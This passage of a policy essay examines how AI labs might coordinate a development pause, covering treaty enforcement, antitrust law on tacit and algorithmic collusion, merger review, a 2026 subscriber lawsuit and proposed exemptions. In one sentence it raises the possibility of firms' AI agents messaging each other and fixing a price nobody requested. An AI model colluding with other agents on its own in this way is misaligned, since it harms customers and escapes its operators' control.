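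Outsiders would face export controls and then sanctions. If an outsider came close to superintelligence, the coalition could move on to cyberattacks and finally seize or disable the outsider's hardware. A member could leave, but it would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters and other dangerous assets. This rule is meant to stop a country from joining, enjoying the benefits and then leaving with everything it needs to sprint to superintelligence.

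Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. The MIRI team cites North Korea as a precedent for punishing a country that leaves a treaty, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. By the team's own reasoning, one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Disabling data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could also start a war. The team accepts that members might abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence themselves if they doubted they could stop an outsider from building it.

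Amodei rejects a halt altogether because he considers it infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is more dangerous, though they concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

The agreement would also concentrate power. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, and could admit others later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the present course creates more. A smaller country would depend on those two governments for access to advanced chips, and could face sanctions from both if it refused to join.

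## What does the law allow?

Governments could sign a treaty to slow AI development, but American labs that made a similar agreement among themselves might be breaking US antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree to do. This restriction removes the easiest way for a larger group to coordinate. In Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets, talking let groups of four or more sellers keep prices high. Rivals who aren't allowed to talk have to rely on signals, such as BP's early price increases in Perth, and signals work best when only a few rivals have to understand and follow them. AI monitoring quickly shows rivals whether the others have followed, but it doesn't give them a way to negotiate terms.

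### Parallel prices without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between at least two independent actors. If thirty petrol stations charge a high price only because each expects the others to match any cut, they have made no agreement and do not break this law, even if drivers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

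In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that such parallel conduct cannot support a lawsuit unless the complaint also contains facts that suggest an agreement. One practical reason for this leniency is that, although a court can order firms to stop meeting, it can hardly order a gas station owner to ignore the price sign across the road.

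Firms take a greater legal risk when they signal to rivals than when they coordinate silently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against "unfair methods of competition", and it has done so against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. The company's chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how their price war could end. European law also prohibits "concerted practices", which cover more than agreements, but it still lets each firm adapt independently to what its rivals do.

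Hovenkamp argues that liability for algorithmic pricing depends on what the people involved agreed to do. On this view, the owners of self-taught algorithms like those of Calvano and colleagues would probably not be liable, as long as each chose its software independently. It is less clear how a court would rule if two firms' AI agents exchanged messages and settled on a price that nobody had asked them to fix.

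### When sellers share data or software

The law is stricter when rivals send their data to the same vendor. The table applies Hovenkamp's account to thirty petrol stations.

| What the stations do | Likely treatment under US federal law |
|---|---|
| Each uses its own software to read and match posted prices | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Each sends confidential data to a vendor, which returns combined figures | Often lawful, but may serve as evidence of price fixing |
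| Each receives a recommended price and may ignore it | Disputed |
| Each promises the vendor to charge the recommended price | Illegal price fixing |

The rent-software company RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords. In private lawsuits against the company, a federal court described the landlords as agreeing to set rents from the pooled data while believing that their competitors did the same. In Hovenkamp's view, that commitment turned an exchange of information into price fixing.

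In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a settlement that bars RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents. The company may still train its models on confidential data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old. In July 2026, the department negotiated another settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used RealPage's software. That settlement also restricts landlords from exchanging sensitive pricing information when they are in a position to discuss prices.

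Using older data lengthens the response lag, but that alone would not stop a small group from coordinating. The concrete makers of Aarhus did so with three-month-old figures. The ban on using current confidential data probably matters more, because it makes it harder for a vendor to choose one price for all its clients.

A federal appeals court was more lenient in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a case about hotels that used the same pricing software. The hotels could let the program post its prices automatically, and usually followed its recommendations, but they did not have to. The court found no unlawful agreement. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong and that the Justice Department's approach to RealPage is better.

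Some states have gone further than federal law. California amended its antitrust law, effective January 2026, to prohibit anyone from distributing a shared pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its prices. Hovenkamp expects a case like *Gibson* to come out differently under this law. A case under it already challenges software that uses competing petrol stations' data to recommend prices and can change prices at the pump. The amendment also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. In 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that recommends rents based on several landlords' data.

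These rules are strictest where software could help the largest groups coordinate. If one vendor sets prices for thirty stations, the stations may act as a single decision-maker, but their contracts with the vendor are evidence of an agreement. Thirty separate programs that read public price signs create no such evidence, but they are also much less likely to coordinate.

### Mergers and the number of rivals

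Since courts can rarely punish tacit coordination, authorities try to block mergers that would make it likely. In 1999, the European Commission stopped Airtours, a British package-holiday company, from buying its rival First Choice, which would have left three large operators. The EU's Court of First Instance overturned this decision in 2002. It held that the Commission has to show three things:

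- each firm can see well enough whether the others are keeping to the common policy
- the threat of retaliation gives each firm a lasting reason to keep to it
- competitors outside the group and customers cannot disrupt it

The court found the Commission's evidence inadequate on all three. For example, tour operators planned their capacity many months before each season, and the court was not convinced that they could follow one another's plans.

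Cheap monitoring makes the first condition easier to meet, so firms' ability to hide their actions from rivals is now a weaker reason to approve a merger. Monitoring has less effect on the other two conditions. An operator that learns within an hour that a rival has booked extra flights still has to find planes and hotel rooms before it can retaliate, and it has no more power over outsiders than before.

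American authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Their 2023 guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If all firms are the same size, the presumption applies when two of seven merge, which raises the index to about 1,840, but not when two of eight merge, which raises it to about 1,560. The guidelines also list pricing algorithms among the tools that make rivals easier to observe.

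Better monitoring gives little reason to extend that presumption to markets with ten or twenty independent firms. Groups of four failed to coordinate in the laboratory even with perfect information, and the coordination in Perth involved only four or five retailers. Authorities should worry more about markets with three or four firms where secrecy used to prevent coordination, as it seems to have done in Aarhus.

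Authorities reviewing mergers need to count decision-makers as well as sellers. If thirty gas stations let three software vendors set their prices and two of the vendors merge, there are still thirty stations, but the market may have gone from three decision-makers to two.

### How authorities can use the same tools

An antitrust authority can also run software that reads every seller's prices or every bid for a contract. The main problem with this software is false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and a program classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 45 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged tenders will be honest. The program is still useful for deciding where to investigate, because the authority can find most of the rigged tenders by examining only 140.

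A suspicious pricing pattern does not prove an agreement. Software could have found Perth's Thursday price increases within weeks, but without evidence of communication, a US court would probably have seen only lawful parallel conduct. Investigators who obtained a firm's pricing program could run the test that Calvano and colleagues used, forcing a price cut in a simulation to see whether the program retaliates. But under current federal law, a program that retaliates is not illegal if its owner adopted it independently.

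AI detection is a bigger threat to cartels than to tacit coordination because cartel members leave records of messages, meetings and calls that software can search. Larger groups depend more on this kind of communication, so better enforcement may lower the number of firms that can collude explicitly, even while better monitoring helps a few rivals coordinate without communicating.

### The lawsuit over the September promises

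On 18 September 2026, six days after leaders of four AI companies publicly endorsed slower development, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

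The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders replied. They also allege that it began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could escape human control if private agreements between profit-making companies determine its safety.

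The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the filing. Such cases can take years. The sums can be large because private plaintiffs who win a federal antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and slower progress made the service worth 5 per cent less for a year, they would lose $120 million and could recover $360 million. Successful plaintiffs can also ask a court to forbid the conduct.

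The plaintiffs would first have to show an agreement. A jury might read the essay and the replies as an offer and three acceptances. But the vague messages help the companies, and each can say it was only giving its own opinion. Proving a loss would also be hard, because the subscribers would have to show what better models they would otherwise have had.

### Should the labs get an exemption?

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in September, when he asked the US government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them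 coordinate a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already raised the concern about "moat-digging", which means protecting a business from competitors. Speaking for himself, he was suspicious of companies that asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, and thought the regulations would keep challengers out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Congress had been more receptive. Earlier in 2026, senators sought to put a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

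In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse". They want an interim structure for safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership. Antitrust history gives some support to their suspicion. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

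The best argument for allowing cooperation is that a lab can achieve little by slowing down alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a coordinated pause might be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to break antitrust law. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they usually treat agreements to restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

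Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work can help prove it was illegal. These include firm commitments, duties to notify the other labs, verification, and consequences for defecting. AI monitoring could therefore make an agreement more effective and easier to prosecute. A court might treat AI more leniently than engineering because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market, but a lab cannot count on that.

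Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption for the labs, and set out several narrower options in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A US law on joint research already requires courts to judge many research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could add an exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Such a law would protect a warning about a dangerous model more clearly than it would protect a promise to slow down.

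The antitrust agencies could act without Congress by issuing guidance. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. But the department can change its mind, and its answer does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so even a sympathetic administration could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit this way.

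The Chamber, a business lobby, consulted an undisclosed number of unnamed experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without any exemption, but testing a rival's model is much safer legally than agreeing with the rival to delay the next one.

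### Separating safety from prices

Any permission would have to let labs restrain dangerous research without helping them keep prices high, but the same monitoring can do both. Suppose evaluators report that none of three labs will finish a new model for three months. Each lab is reassured that no rival is rushing ahead, but also learns that it can keep its subscription price up until then without facing a better product. Felstead warns that sharing release dates or pricing plans could weaken competition in this way.

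Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four versions of a coordinated pause, in which labs stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk of each, and adds a fifth design in which an auditor only reports.

| Design | Antitrust risk | What holds a lab back |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Public pressure and rivals' possible responses |
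| An auditor reports who complied, and each lab decides how to respond | Probably low if the labs have not agreed on a response | Rivals' possible responses |
| Each lab promises a shared auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Lower than for a signed agreement, but real | Its contract with the auditor |
| The labs sign an agreement to pause | High | The agreement |
| A law requires labs to pause | None from obeying the law | Legal penalties |

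When labs make promises to a shared auditor, the auditor is in much the same position as RealPage, which also had a separate contract with each competitor. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a court might see the arrangement as a joint restriction on output.

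An auditor that only reports is legally safer, but the labs would again have to coordinate tacitly. They would know much more about one another without having agreed what to do about a breach. An independent standards body could publish a clear limit, which would give the labs a focal point they had not negotiated. This might help a somewhat larger group coordinate, though a lab could still reject the limit or ignore a rival's breach.

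The auditor could also leave out prices, customers and release dates, but a report that a company is keeping to a limit on development speed would still tell rivals something about its future products. The reports that reveal least about competition therefore tend to cover commitments, such as running safety tests, that do little to slow development.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Legislation would also make the number of labs less important, since each lab would have to fear the regulator however many rivals it had. But an American law would not bind Chinese labs, and strict requirements could protect established companies from newcomers, as Ferguson fears. The Defense Production Act could be a halfway measure. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence,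 and may protect participants from antitrust liability. It is uncertain whether a pause in AI research would qualify.

A public supervisor could also compare labs' prices and costs before and during a slowdown to check whether they were using it to overcharge customers. The results would be hard to interpret, since even without overcharging, AI prices might stop falling because fewer new models were coming out.
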